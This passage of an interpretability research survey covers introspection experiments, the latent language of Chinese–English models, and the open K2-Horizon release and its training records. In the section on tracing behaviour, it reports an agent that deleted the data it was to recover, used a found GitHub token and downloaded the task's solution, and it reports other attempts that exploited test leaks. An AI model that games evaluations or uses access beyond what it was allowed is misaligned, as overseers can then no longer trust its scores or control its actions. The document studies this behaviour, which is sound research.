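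Like Claude, the open models give few or no false positives under the standard prompt, miss many injections, and are strongly affected by post-training. But we can't tell from these figures whether an open model matches Opus 4.1, because its 20% counts only trials where it also identified the right concept, which the detection rates above don't require.

The studies also count incoherent answers differently. The largest replication excluded them, while Macar and colleagues counted them as failures to detect. If 10 of 100 answers are coherent and 5 of those claim detection, the rate is 50% by the first method and 5% by the second. The difference matters most for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed injections so strong that many answers were incoherent at later layers.

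Strength numbers can't be compared either, since a vector's effect depends on its length and on the length of the activation it is added to. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* instead scales every injection to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. Using that scale at the same relative depths in Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B would be a much fairer test of how model size affects detection.

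## Which language Chinese–English models work in internally

Chinese companies trained Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 on large amounts of both Chinese and English text. When one of these models answers a Chinese question in Chinese, its middle layers might represent the answer in a form close to Chinese words, English words, or neither.

Researchers often compute probes and steering vectors from English text. If a model represents ideas the same way in both languages, these should also work on Chinese text, but they don't always. The features for toxic text that Alibaba's team selected using English examples worked much less well in Chinese.

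A model's latent language is the language whose tokens best match its intermediate activations, whatever language the model reads or writes. Researchers usually measure it with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to those intermediate activations.

### "Flower" between "fleur" and "花"

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of the models' training text and Chinese only 0.13%, or about 2.6 billion tokens. The researchers used three tasks in which the next word is obvious:

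- **Translation.** The prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. Other versions start from German or Russian.
- **Repetition.** The model copies a Chinese word after four examples of copying.
- **Cloze.** The model fills in the missing word in a sentence that describes it, such as one about something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

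They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, and used 139 of them. The probability of language ℓ at layer j is

P(ℓ, j) = sum of P(t | hⱼ) over all tokens t in W(ℓ)

Here hⱼ is the activation at the prompt's last token after layer j, P(t | hⱼ) is the logit lens probability of token t, and W(ℓ) is the set of tokens that can begin the right answer in language ℓ. For Chinese and English, this set normally has one member because of how the researchers chose the words. French, German and Russian words often split into several tokens or begin with a space, so more than one token may count. The researchers then averaged the result over all prompts. The values for Chinese and English usually add up to less than 1 because some of the probability goes to wrong words.

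One of the translation prompts ends with these two lines, in which 中文 means "Chinese" and 山 means "mountain":

```
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

In one example, Llama 2 7B is given a prompt that contains only French and Chinese, and the correct next token is 花 ("flower"). In the first half of the model's layers, the logit lens shows no sensible candidate. The English word "flower" then becomes the top token, although the prompt contains no English, and 花 overtakes it only near the last layer.

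The 70B model goes through the same stages on average when it translates into Chinese:

| Layers of Llama 2 70B | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

A random choice among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, all equally likely, has 15 bits of uncertainty, and a choice among two to four equally likely tokens has 1–2 bits. Token energy measures how closely an activation lines up with the vectors that the output layer uses to score each token. The low token energy in layers 41 to 70 means that most of the activation is unrelated to predicting the next token, even while the lens clearly shows an English word.

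The cloze task gave a similar pattern at all three sizes. In the repetition task, however, Chinese rose at the same time as English, so even Llama 2 doesn't always have a separate English stage.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is an English pivot, in which the model translates the French word into English, works with the English word, and translates the result into Chinese.

Another explanation is that the model uses language-neutral concepts, which happen to lie closer to English output vectors. Even a small difference could make the logit lens strongly favour English, because the lens scores each token by the dot product of its output vector with the activation, then turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential. If an activation for the concept of a flower scored 12 with "flower" and 9 with 花, the lens would make the English word about 20 (e³) times as likely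 as the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because of the low token energy.

A third possibility is that a model's latent language depends on the mix of languages in its training data. Llama 2's latent language would then be English because it was trained mostly on English, and a model trained on a lot of both Chinese and English would have two latent languages. It would use whichever is closer to the language of the task.

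The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model trained heavily on both languages.

| Explanation | Middle layers, Chinese task | Middle layers, English task | Effect of suppressing the English word in a Chinese task |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot | English | English | The answer fails |
| Neutral concepts | Whichever language has the closer output vectors, or neither | Probably the same as in the Chinese task | Little |
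| Training mix | Chinese | English | Little |

The last two explanations are compatible, because the training mix could determine which output vectors lie closest to a shared concept. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes a similar division in the literature, between the view that the concept space is centred on the main training language and the view that it belongs to no language.

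### Bilingual models other than Qwen

The clearest case of two latent languages comes from Japanese. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models with 13 billion parameters on the same three tasks, using 166 words and phrases:

| Model | Training | Latent language in Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens, 0.1% Japanese | English |
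| Swallow | Llama 2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half Japanese and half English | mainly Japanese |

When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled in blanks in Japanese, English was almost absent from its middle layers. The model had hardly seen Chinese or French in training. Japanese was much more likely than English when it had to produce Chinese, and English was more likely when it had to produce French. This fits the training-mix explanation well. By analogy, a Chinese–English model might use Chinese internally when producing Japanese and English when producing French.

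Swallow's results were less consistent. Japanese was more prominent when the model translated Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese. Japanese also appeared in its middle layers even though only about 4% of all the text it learned from, including Llama 2's original training data, was Japanese. This shows that the proportions of languages in the training data don't determine the latent language on their own, and recent training may count for more than earlier training.

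Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested a model trained mainly on Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan-2. Their measure doesn't need a known right answer, so it works on ordinary text. They first estimated how strongly each token w indicates each language z, using token frequencies in web text. If "flower" made up 50 in a million English tokens and 1 in a million Chinese ones, it would count as 98% English when only these two languages are compared. They then added up the whole vocabulary:

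P(z | h) = sum of P(z | w) × P(w | h) over all tokens w

On Wikipedia sentences, Llama's middle layers leaned towards English even when the text was Chinese. Baichuan-2's middle layers leaned towards Chinese on English text, and only its final layers moved to English.

The Baichuan-2 result is therefore strong evidence against a universal English pivot. A shared concept that lies closer to Chinese output vectors explains it more naturally than translation through each model's main language, since translating English into Chinese and back would do little to help a model continue an English sentence. The result also counts against the simplest form of the training-mix explanation, in which English tasks would make a model work internally in English. However, Baichuan-2's training may have been too heavily Chinese for a second latent language to appear.

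BLOOM, a multilingual model with a fairly balanced training mix, had no clear latent language. The tokens closest to its middle-layer activations were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. But its activations for English sentences and their Chinese translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. So a model can represent the same idea similarly in two languages even when its middle layers don't map to a readable word for it.

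### What researchers have found in Qwen

The studies of Qwen seem to contradict each other. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5 and found no English stage in its middle layers. In Mistral 7B, a mainly English model, it found English before the final answer in Chinese, Japanese and Russian versions of the task of classifying product reviews as positive or negative.

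This would be an important difference, but the paper reports the Qwen result in a single sentence, with no numbers or plot. It doesn't give the model's size either, though its other experiments use versions of Qwen1.5 with 1.8, 4 and 14 billion parameters. The paper also doesn't report what appeared instead of English. Qwen1.5 might have had a Chinese stage, as the training-mix explanation predicts, or no readable stage, like BLOOM.

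*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5. It used 2,000 fill-in-the-blank questions about geography and culture in each of three languages. Before each question, it inserted text about an English-, Japanese- or Chinese-speaking region, filling 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length. The study applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers and used a language-identification program to label the language of each resulting token. It then scored each language's stability from layer to layer and reported the most stable one.

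For Qwen2.5, this was English in 33 of 35 combinations of question language, inserted language and text length. The two exceptions were both Chinese questions with Chinese text. But the program had to label every token as English, Chinese or Japanese, so it could count a meaningless fragment in Latin letters as English. A single token also provides little evidence of its language. Such mislabeling is a serious concern because Wu and colleagues found that BLOOM's middle layers mostly showed symbols.

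The study mainly aimed to find out whether models are more accurate when their latent language is stable. For Qwen2.5 on English questions, the correlation between the instability score and accuracy ranged from −0.94 to −0.25, so accuracy tended to fall as the latent language became less stable. For Gemma 3, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, so accuracy tended to rise with instability. Each correlation is based on only five text lengths, so its absolute value must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Gemma 3's instability scores also barely varied, ranging from 0.02 to 0.03.

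The test was even less informative for Chinese. Qwen2.5 answered at most 1% of the Chinese questions correctly, which is surprisingly low for a model trained heavily on Chinese and suggests a problem with the format or the scoring. With so few correct answers, the results can't show whether a latent language affects performance. The study concludes that a consistent latent language isn't always necessary for good performance, and its Chinese results can't support a stronger claim.

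Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, compared Qwen3-8B with two models derived from it. Qwen3-Swallow had further training on Japanese text, and Jinnai trained CAT-Thinking from Qwen3-Swallow to write its reasoning in Japanese. Jinnai used the logit lens to read the top five tokens in each layer at the start of the reasoning, on 50 English science questions from GPQA.

Qwen3-8B shifted to English at an earlier layer than the other two models, though Jinnai also saw many Chinese tokens when inspecting its layers by hand. The measurement covers only the first token of the reasoning. If Qwen3-8B usually opens with a stock word, as DeepSeek-R1 does with "Okay", the result may reflect how the model arrives at that word rather than how it represents the science question.

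The three studies could conflict because Qwen1.5, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had different training data, or because the studies used different tasks and measures. The evidence is consistent with English playing a growing role in newer Qwen models, but a researcher would have to run the same test on all three generations to show it.

### Tests that change the activations

The logit lens shows which words an activation resembles, but not how the model uses that activation. Activation patching can test this directly. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used it to study word translation in Llama 2 7B.

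In one example, the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time:

| Patched layers | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon, in Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon, in Italian |
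| 17–31 | libro | book, in Italian |

The model outputs "limone", which isn't the answer to either prompt, because the patch has replaced the output language but not yet the concept. The language and the concept must therefore enter the activation at different layers.

They also tested whether a concept's representation depends on the language of the word. They averaged the activations for the same concept from five prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average at the word to be translated. If each activation is the sum of a concept part c and a language part, then

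average = c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅)/5

and the concept survives. If the model stored a separate version of "book" for every language, the average should be a confusing mixture. In fact, the model translated the averaged concept into Chinese better than a concept from a single prompt.

The averages also worked in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Qwen1.5 7B, a Chinese–English model. Qwen1.5 7B therefore also seems to have concepts that several languages share.

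This result alone doesn't rule out an English pivot. If the model first turned every input word into the English "book", all five activations would contain the same English word, and averaging them would do no harm. The averaging and lens results together make a pivot less likely in Qwen1.5, since Zhang and colleagues found no English stage in that family. But they don't give the size of the model they examined, so the two results may come from different models.

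Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, present the best evidence that models work internally in English. They had four models write 720 sentences each, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens readings before the model wrote the word. The table shows the results for Mandarin.

| Model | Languages the model was trained for | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the layers |
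|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

English appeared less often in models made for more languages, which fits the training-mix explanation, though the models also differ in size and architecture. English appeared mostly for nouns and verbs. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English equivalents of "le" or "du".

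None of these models is trained heavily on Chinese. The measure also doesn't check whether the Chinese word appeared alongside the English one, so a model with two latent languages could still get a high English score.

Schut and colleagues then steered the models to write about a chosen topic in a chosen language. Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that the models select content words in an English-centred space. But English vectors could also work better because these models are best at English and represent English sentences more clearly.

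Running this test on a Chinese–English model would help separate the explanations. If English vectors still steered Chinese text better than Chinese vectors did, the case for an English-centred space would be much stronger. If both worked equally well, shared concepts would be more likely. To test for a pivot directly, a researcher could remove the activation's component along the output vector of "flower". If the model depends on the English word, it should then fail to produce 花. Removing the vector of an unrelated English word would show how much damage the edit itself causes. Even so, a failure would not prove that the model pivots through English, because the edit would also remove part of any language-neutral concept that lies close to "flower".

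### What the measurements can miss

Chinese and Japanese share many characters. For example, 花 means "flower" in both, so it couldn't show which language a model was using. Zhong and colleagues therefore chose word pairs that are written differently, such as 原则 in Chinese and 原則 in Japanese for "principle". Jinnai couldn't separate the two languages by token and only compared English with non-English tokens. A high non-English score in Qwen3-8B could therefore come from Chinese tokens, even on a Japanese question.

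Splitting words into tokens can also bias the comparison towards English. All of Wendler and colleagues' Chinese words are single tokens, compared with only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. For most of the other languages, English appeared first even in the repetition task, while for Chinese the two languages rose together. The English stage may therefore result partly from how Llama 2 splits words.

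Zhong and colleagues handle longer words by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. Suppose the lens gives the first token of a Japanese word a probability of 0.5. They add that token to the prompt, run the model again and read the second token's probability at the same layer. If it is 0.8, the word as a whole gets

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

A single-token English word with a probability of 0.5 would then score higher, even though the model gave the first tokens equal probability. There is also a bias in the other direction, because when the lens decodes the second token, the prompt already contains the start of the Japanese word, which makes the rest easier to predict.

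The lens's most basic limitation is that it misses information that isn't in output form. Any part of an activation at right angles to every output vector adds nothing to any token's score, however important it is to later layers. Patching shows that in Llama 2 7B, the activation already determines the output language from layer 12, but the lens doesn't show the Chinese word strongly until about the last five layers. The model has therefore already stored the instruction to answer in Chinese while the lens still shows "flower".

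A trained lens doesn't solve this problem. The tuned lens learns to convert each layer's activations into the model's final prediction, so it could hide an intermediate English stage by converting it into Chinese. The Jacobian lens raises a related concern because its matrix is averaged over a sample of text, and a mostly English sample might favour English words.

### The language of written reasoning

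The latent language is distinct from the language of a model's chain of thought, though the two are easy to confuse. The chain of thought is made of ordinary output tokens, which anyone can read without access to the model's internals. A model might write its reasoning in English while its middle layers lean towards Chinese, or the other way round.

Jinnai's models, Qwen3-Swallow and CAT-Thinking, wrote their reasoning in different languages, but on English science questions their lens readings were similar through most layers. In the last few layers, Qwen3-Swallow moved towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking towards non-English ones. We therefore can't tell what a model's middle layers represent from the language it writes in.

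Written reasoning also doesn't always match the language of the question. On three Japanese benchmarks, only 33–43% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning texts contained any hiragana, a script used only for Japanese. The share written mainly in Japanese may be lower, because a single character was enough to count. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese hardly helped. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained Japanese, the same number as after 4,000. The training worked on Qwen3-Swallow within a few hundred steps, which suggests that Qwen3-8B first needed more training on Japanese text.

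A researcher can also change the written language without training. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) translates the phrase "Okay, the user is asking" into another language and inserts it at the start of the reasoning, so that the model continues in that language. The study then measures how far the activations at each layer differ from those during English reasoning, using 1 minus cosine similarity. This shows how much the written language changes the activations, but a difference between Chinese and English doesn't show which, if either, is the latent language.

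### Extending the tests to Kimi K2

The largest model in these studies is Mixtral 8x22B, with 141 billion total and 39 billion active parameters. The models trained heavily on Chinese are smaller. Baichuan-2 has 7 billion parameters, the Qwen3 model has 8 billion, and no open-weight Qwen2.5 model has more than 72 billion. None of these studies includes DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 or Qwen3-235B.

Among dense models, the lens and patching results changed little from Llama 2 7B to 70B. The patching effect therefore replicates, but only across a tenfold increase in size and in models trained mostly on English.

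For mixture-of-experts models, routing offers some indirect evidence. Ye and colleagues found a group of tokens that included "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. This fits the idea that the two languages share concepts, though a shared route doesn't show that the experts receive the same representation.

The logit lens test would take very little computation on Kimi K2. Wendler and colleagues used 353 translation prompts. If each prompt is about 50 tokens long, running them all through Kimi K2 would take roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 at peak speed could do in about one second. Saving the last token's activation at every layer would take 309 MB. The researcher would have to choose new words that are single tokens in Kimi K2's vocabulary.

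The averaging test should also work on Kimi K2, despite the usual problem that a patch can send a token to different experts. Dumas and colleagues overwrite the word's activation at the chosen layer and every later one, so the next overwrite removes whatever a different expert adds for that token. Only later tokens could still change the answer by going to different experts.

A full test would use Chinese, English, French and Japanese tasks, because the training-mix explanation predicts that the latent language changes with the task. Moonshot released both the base and post-trained weights of Kimi K2, so running the same prompts on both could also show whether post-training moved the middle layers towards English or mainly changed the last few layers, as in Jinnai's Japanese model.

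## K2-Horizon and what open weights leave out

Researchers can't tell from Kimi K2's base and post-trained weights alone when its latent language emerged during pretraining, or how much Chinese text Moonshot used. Answering such questions requires records of the training, which most open-weight releases leave out.

K2-Horizon is a family of six models whose developers published most of these records. It comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and is unrelated to Kimi K2. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The table lists four things that developers often withhold.

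| Missing | Question that stays open | Available for K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts taught the model a fact or habit? | 21.6 TB of pretraining data, and programs for regenerating later data |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When did a mechanism form, and how suddenly? | 380 checkpoints, 68 of them from the largest model |
| Base model | Did post-training create a behaviour or bring out an existing one? | Checkpoints from every stage of training |
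| Record of other models' outputs | Did the model copy a behaviour from another model? | Names of the models that wrote IFM's own synthetic data |

The last row matters for GLM-5, for example, whose remarks about being tested may have come from another model's text.

### What IFM released

MBZUAI (2026) announced the models on 3 September 2026. At first only the final checkpoint of the largest model was available. In the model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM promised to release the model's data, training code and earlier checkpoints later. The technical report, *K2-Horizon*, followed in November with links to all of these, plus logs from 58 training runs.

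The published data are still not the whole training set. IFM also prepared about 9.4 trillion tokens from other groups' public datasets and 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual text, and it doesn't redistribute either. Researchers can get much of this from the original publishers. But searching IFM's 21.6 TB alone can't show that the model wasn't trained on a particular text.

For the later stages of training, IFM released the programs that generated the data. Much of this data was generated by language models, and running the programs again would produce different text. A researcher can therefore learn what kind of examples the model was trained on, but not always the exact ones.

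IFM documents its use of other models' outputs in unusual detail. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b solved mathematics problems, and gpt-oss-120b also wrote 259 million programming tasks. It ended 73% of these tasks with "Good luck!", which IFM removed. If IFM had left the phrase in and not disclosed its source, an outsider might have taken it for a habit K2-Horizon had developed by itself. For fine-tuning, IFM mainly used outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

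This means gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and K2-Horizon are not independent of each other. If all three share a mechanism, K2-Horizon may have learned it from the other two. The record also goes back only one step, since it doesn't cover what Moonshot used to train Kimi K3.

The synthetic data also make the distinction between base and post-trained models less clear. Nearly 17% of the pretraining corpus is worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and some of the rest is chat data that IFM turned into plain text. Even an early checkpoint may therefore have learned behaviors that other developers add in post-training.

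### How it compares with other open models

The largest model in Olmo 3, an earlier fully open release, is dense, so it uses all 32 billion of its parameters for each token. K2-Horizon's largest model has nearly twelve times as many parameters but uses fewer than 32 billion for each token.

The table compares it with four other open-weight models. All scores are percentages.

| Test | K2-Horizon (375B) | GLM-5.2 (753B) | MiniMax M3 (428B) | Inkling (975B) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (550B) |
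|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 34.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a terminal) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 38.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

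K2-Horizon is a strong open model, though somewhat behind the best one. GLM-5.2, which has twice as many parameters, scores higher on 14 of the 17 measures for which IFM reports results for both models. IFM ran some of these tests itself. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, gives K2-Horizon 31 points on a combined index in *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, where the median for comparable models is 18.

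### Tracing a behaviour through training

IFM first trained the largest model on ordinary text prediction, ending with a stage called mid-training. It then used reinforcement learning to make five specialist copies, merged them into one model, and fine-tuned the result on example transcripts. This process markedly changed the model's results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The last column shows how often the model held back instead of giving a wrong answer.

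| Checkpoint | Correct answers | Held back when it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| End of mid-training | 23.5% | 15.1% |
| After reinforcement learning and merging | 24.5% | 34.9% |
| Final release | 23.0% | 74.7% |

The model had about as much knowledge at the end of post-training as at the start, but it was far more likely to answer that it didn't know. A researcher could train a probe on the mid-training checkpoint to predict which questions the model will get wrong. If the probe works, the checkpoint already contained information about the limits of its knowledge, and post-training may only have connected that information to the model's answers. To test this, the researcher could copy activations from the final model into the checkpoint and see whether it starts to decline questions more often.

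Such a swap makes sense only if the two checkpoints represent information in a similar way. A check that IFM ran before merging the specialists is encouraging. A weight matrix can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ

where V holds the directions that the matrix reads from, U the directions that it writes to, and Σ a strength for each pair. In the attention and shared-expert matrices, reinforcement learning turned the directions by a median of only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the specialist. Putting the original strengths back lost a median of 1.4% of the change. But this covers neither the routed experts nor the fine-tuning, which used another 330 billion tokens and had the larger effect on holding back.

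IFM itself traced a simpler behaviour, using transcripts instead of activations. When a terminal command hangs, a good agent waits. At the end of mid-training, the model instead got stuck sending repeated interrupt or exit commands in 12.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Reinforcement learning reduced this rate only to 11.6%, while fine-tuning reduced it to below 1%. In the fine-tuning transcripts, the agent waits in 70.1% of the turns that follow unchanged output. In the comparable part of the last mid-training stage, it waits in none of 446 such turns.

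IFM concludes that the fine-tuning data explain the change. The data probably explain why waiting became the model's standard response, but not how it began, because waits already made up about half of the repeated commands after reinforcement learning, which included no transcripts of this kind.

A stronger test would repeat the fine-tuning without the waiting examples. At six operations per active parameter per token, this would take about 4.7 × 10²² operations for the largest model. On rented H200s, it would cost about $175,000 at 40% of peak speed or $700,000 at 10%, not counting attention over long texts. By the same calculation, repeating the fine-tuning of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, which used 250 billion tokens, would cost about $21,000 at 40%, so the smaller models are a better place to start.

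The records also suggest a possible origin for a kind of cheating. In an audit of 500 successful Terminal-Bench attempts, a judge model flagged 24 as exploiting leaked information or the test setup. Counting these as failures would lower the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one flagged attempt, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found a GitHub access token on the machine, and downloaded the task's official solution.

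IFM reports elsewhere that it put a GitHub token on the machines it used for reinforcement learning. The token at first mistakenly gave agents access to private repositories that contained task solutions, so reinforcement learning may have rewarded the model for looking for solutions there. This is only a hypothesis, because the model could also have learned to do this from another model's transcripts or worked it out during the task. A first test would be to run the same task many times on the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If IFM had released only the final weights, nobody outside it would know that this token existed.

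### Dating mechanisms and comparing sizes

Researchers could also use the 68 checkpoints to study when mechanisms found in other large models form during training. For example, they could look for super experts in each checkpoint and see whether they appear early or late, suddenly or gradually. At 16 bits, a checkpoint takes up 758 GB and fits on one H200 node. If loading and testing take an hour each, the whole series costs about $2,900 at Nebius's price.

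The checkpoints would show only roughly when a mechanism formed. If they were evenly spaced over the 17 trillion tokens of training, they would be about 250 billion tokens apart, so a mechanism that forms in the first few billion tokens could already be complete in the earliest checkpoint.

The smaller models allow cleaner comparisons of size. The dense models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same batches of text in the same order, so differences between them can't come from the data. The dense 3.7-billion-parameter model and a 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model form another such pair. Both have a residual stream of 2,560 numbers and use about 4 billion parameters per token. Comparing them comes close to the test missing from studies of expert specialisation, although the larger model also has more layers and an unusual form of attention.

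The 375-billion-parameter model is not part of this controlled set. IFM pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 22 trillion and changed the mix of texts partway through. Tracing a mechanism from 32 to 375 billion parameters is therefore a less controlled comparison than tracing it from 7 to 32 billion.

The published language counts would also help test whether the training mix determines a model's latent language. IFM prepared 753 billion tokens of French, 512 billion of Arabic and only 78 billion of Chinese. If the mix does determine it, French and Arabic should be more visible than Chinese in the middle layers when the model works in those languages.

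Outside researchers have had little time to use any of this. IFM's own analyses show what to look for but don't identify a mechanism inside the model.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

If someone found out what makes K2-Horizon withhold an answer, many people would want to know whether GPT-5.6 or Claude works the same way, but outsiders can't inspect those models to check.

Barez and colleagues discuss a narrower version of this question, which they call the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers study SAEs and similar networks as proxies for the model itself. A proxy can reproduce the model's behaviour and still contain circuits that the model lacks. The reverse error is more dangerous, because the model may have a deception circuit even if researchers find none in the proxy.

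An open model is a looser proxy than an SAE. Anyone with the original activations can measure an SAE's reconstruction error. Nobody trained K2-Horizon to reproduce Claude's activations, and only Anthropic could measure how much the two models' activations differ.

One argument for using open models anyway is that they trail the best closed models by only a few months, so they can do many of the same tasks and must have some mechanism for doing them. Developers also share methods. IFM took the depth and width of its larger dense models from Qwen3 and based its expert layers on a DeepSeek design. Closed developers publish less, but they too train large transformers on huge amounts of text and then apply reinforcement learning. Some open models may also have learned from closed models' outputs, which would make the two behave more alike.

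The behavioural evidence for this argument is mixed. On Terminal-Bench, K2-Horizon spends 11.7% of its turns checking its work, compared with 10.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 11.8% for GPT-5.5. But K2-Horizon averages 24.9 turns per task, more than twice as many as either of the other models.

The argument is weakest on post-training. K2-Horizon and GPT-5.6 Terra score almost the same on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, at 87.3% and 89.6%. But on factual questions they can't answer correctly, K2-Horizon declines to answer 74.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra only 10.2%. Claude Sonnet 5, which is also closed, declines 60.6% of the time, closer to K2-Horizon than to GPT-5.6 Terra. A study of how K2-Horizon declines to answer could therefore be a poor guide to GPT-5.6 Terra.

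The architecture of closed models is also unknown. If one of them has parallel residual streams like DeepSeek-V4's, a result about a particular layer of K2-Horizon may have no clear counterpart in that model. Distillation does not guarantee that two models work alike, because a student model learns to produce its teacher's text and may compute it differently. All the teachers IFM names are open-weight models, so distillation gives K2-Horizon no direct link to a closed one.

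How far a finding carries over from open models to closed ones probably depends on what it is about. Mechanisms that help predict almost any text, such as looking up which character did what, seem more likely to be shared than decisions that each company shapes in post-training, such as when to refuse or hold back. Studying an open model can also show that a mechanism is possible in a model of this kind, but not that a closed model lacks one.

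### Evidence that could settle it

Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions to check a proxy. A researcher changes the same piece of information in the proxy and in the original and sees whether both answers change in the same way. For a closed model, only the developer and those it gives access to can do this.

Outsiders could still publish predictions based on open models, such as the relative depth at which a patch should change "coffee" to "beer" in the belief-tracking stories. The developer would then test them by running the same prompts on its closed model and report every result. If 17 of 20 predictions held, the true success rate would probably lie between 62% and 97%. OpenAI and Google are well placed to do this because they have both open-weight and closed models.

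Studies of concept injection and of steering against test awareness allow only partial comparisons between closed and open models, because researchers didn't use the same settings and controls on both.

Researchers could use open models alone to test whether findings from some models predict what they will find in another. A group could study K2-Horizon and Kimi K2, then write down what it expects to find in GLM-5 before examining it. If most predictions failed, there would be little reason to trust predictions about closed models based on open ones. Success would be weaker evidence that such predictions work, because open developers borrow so much from one another.
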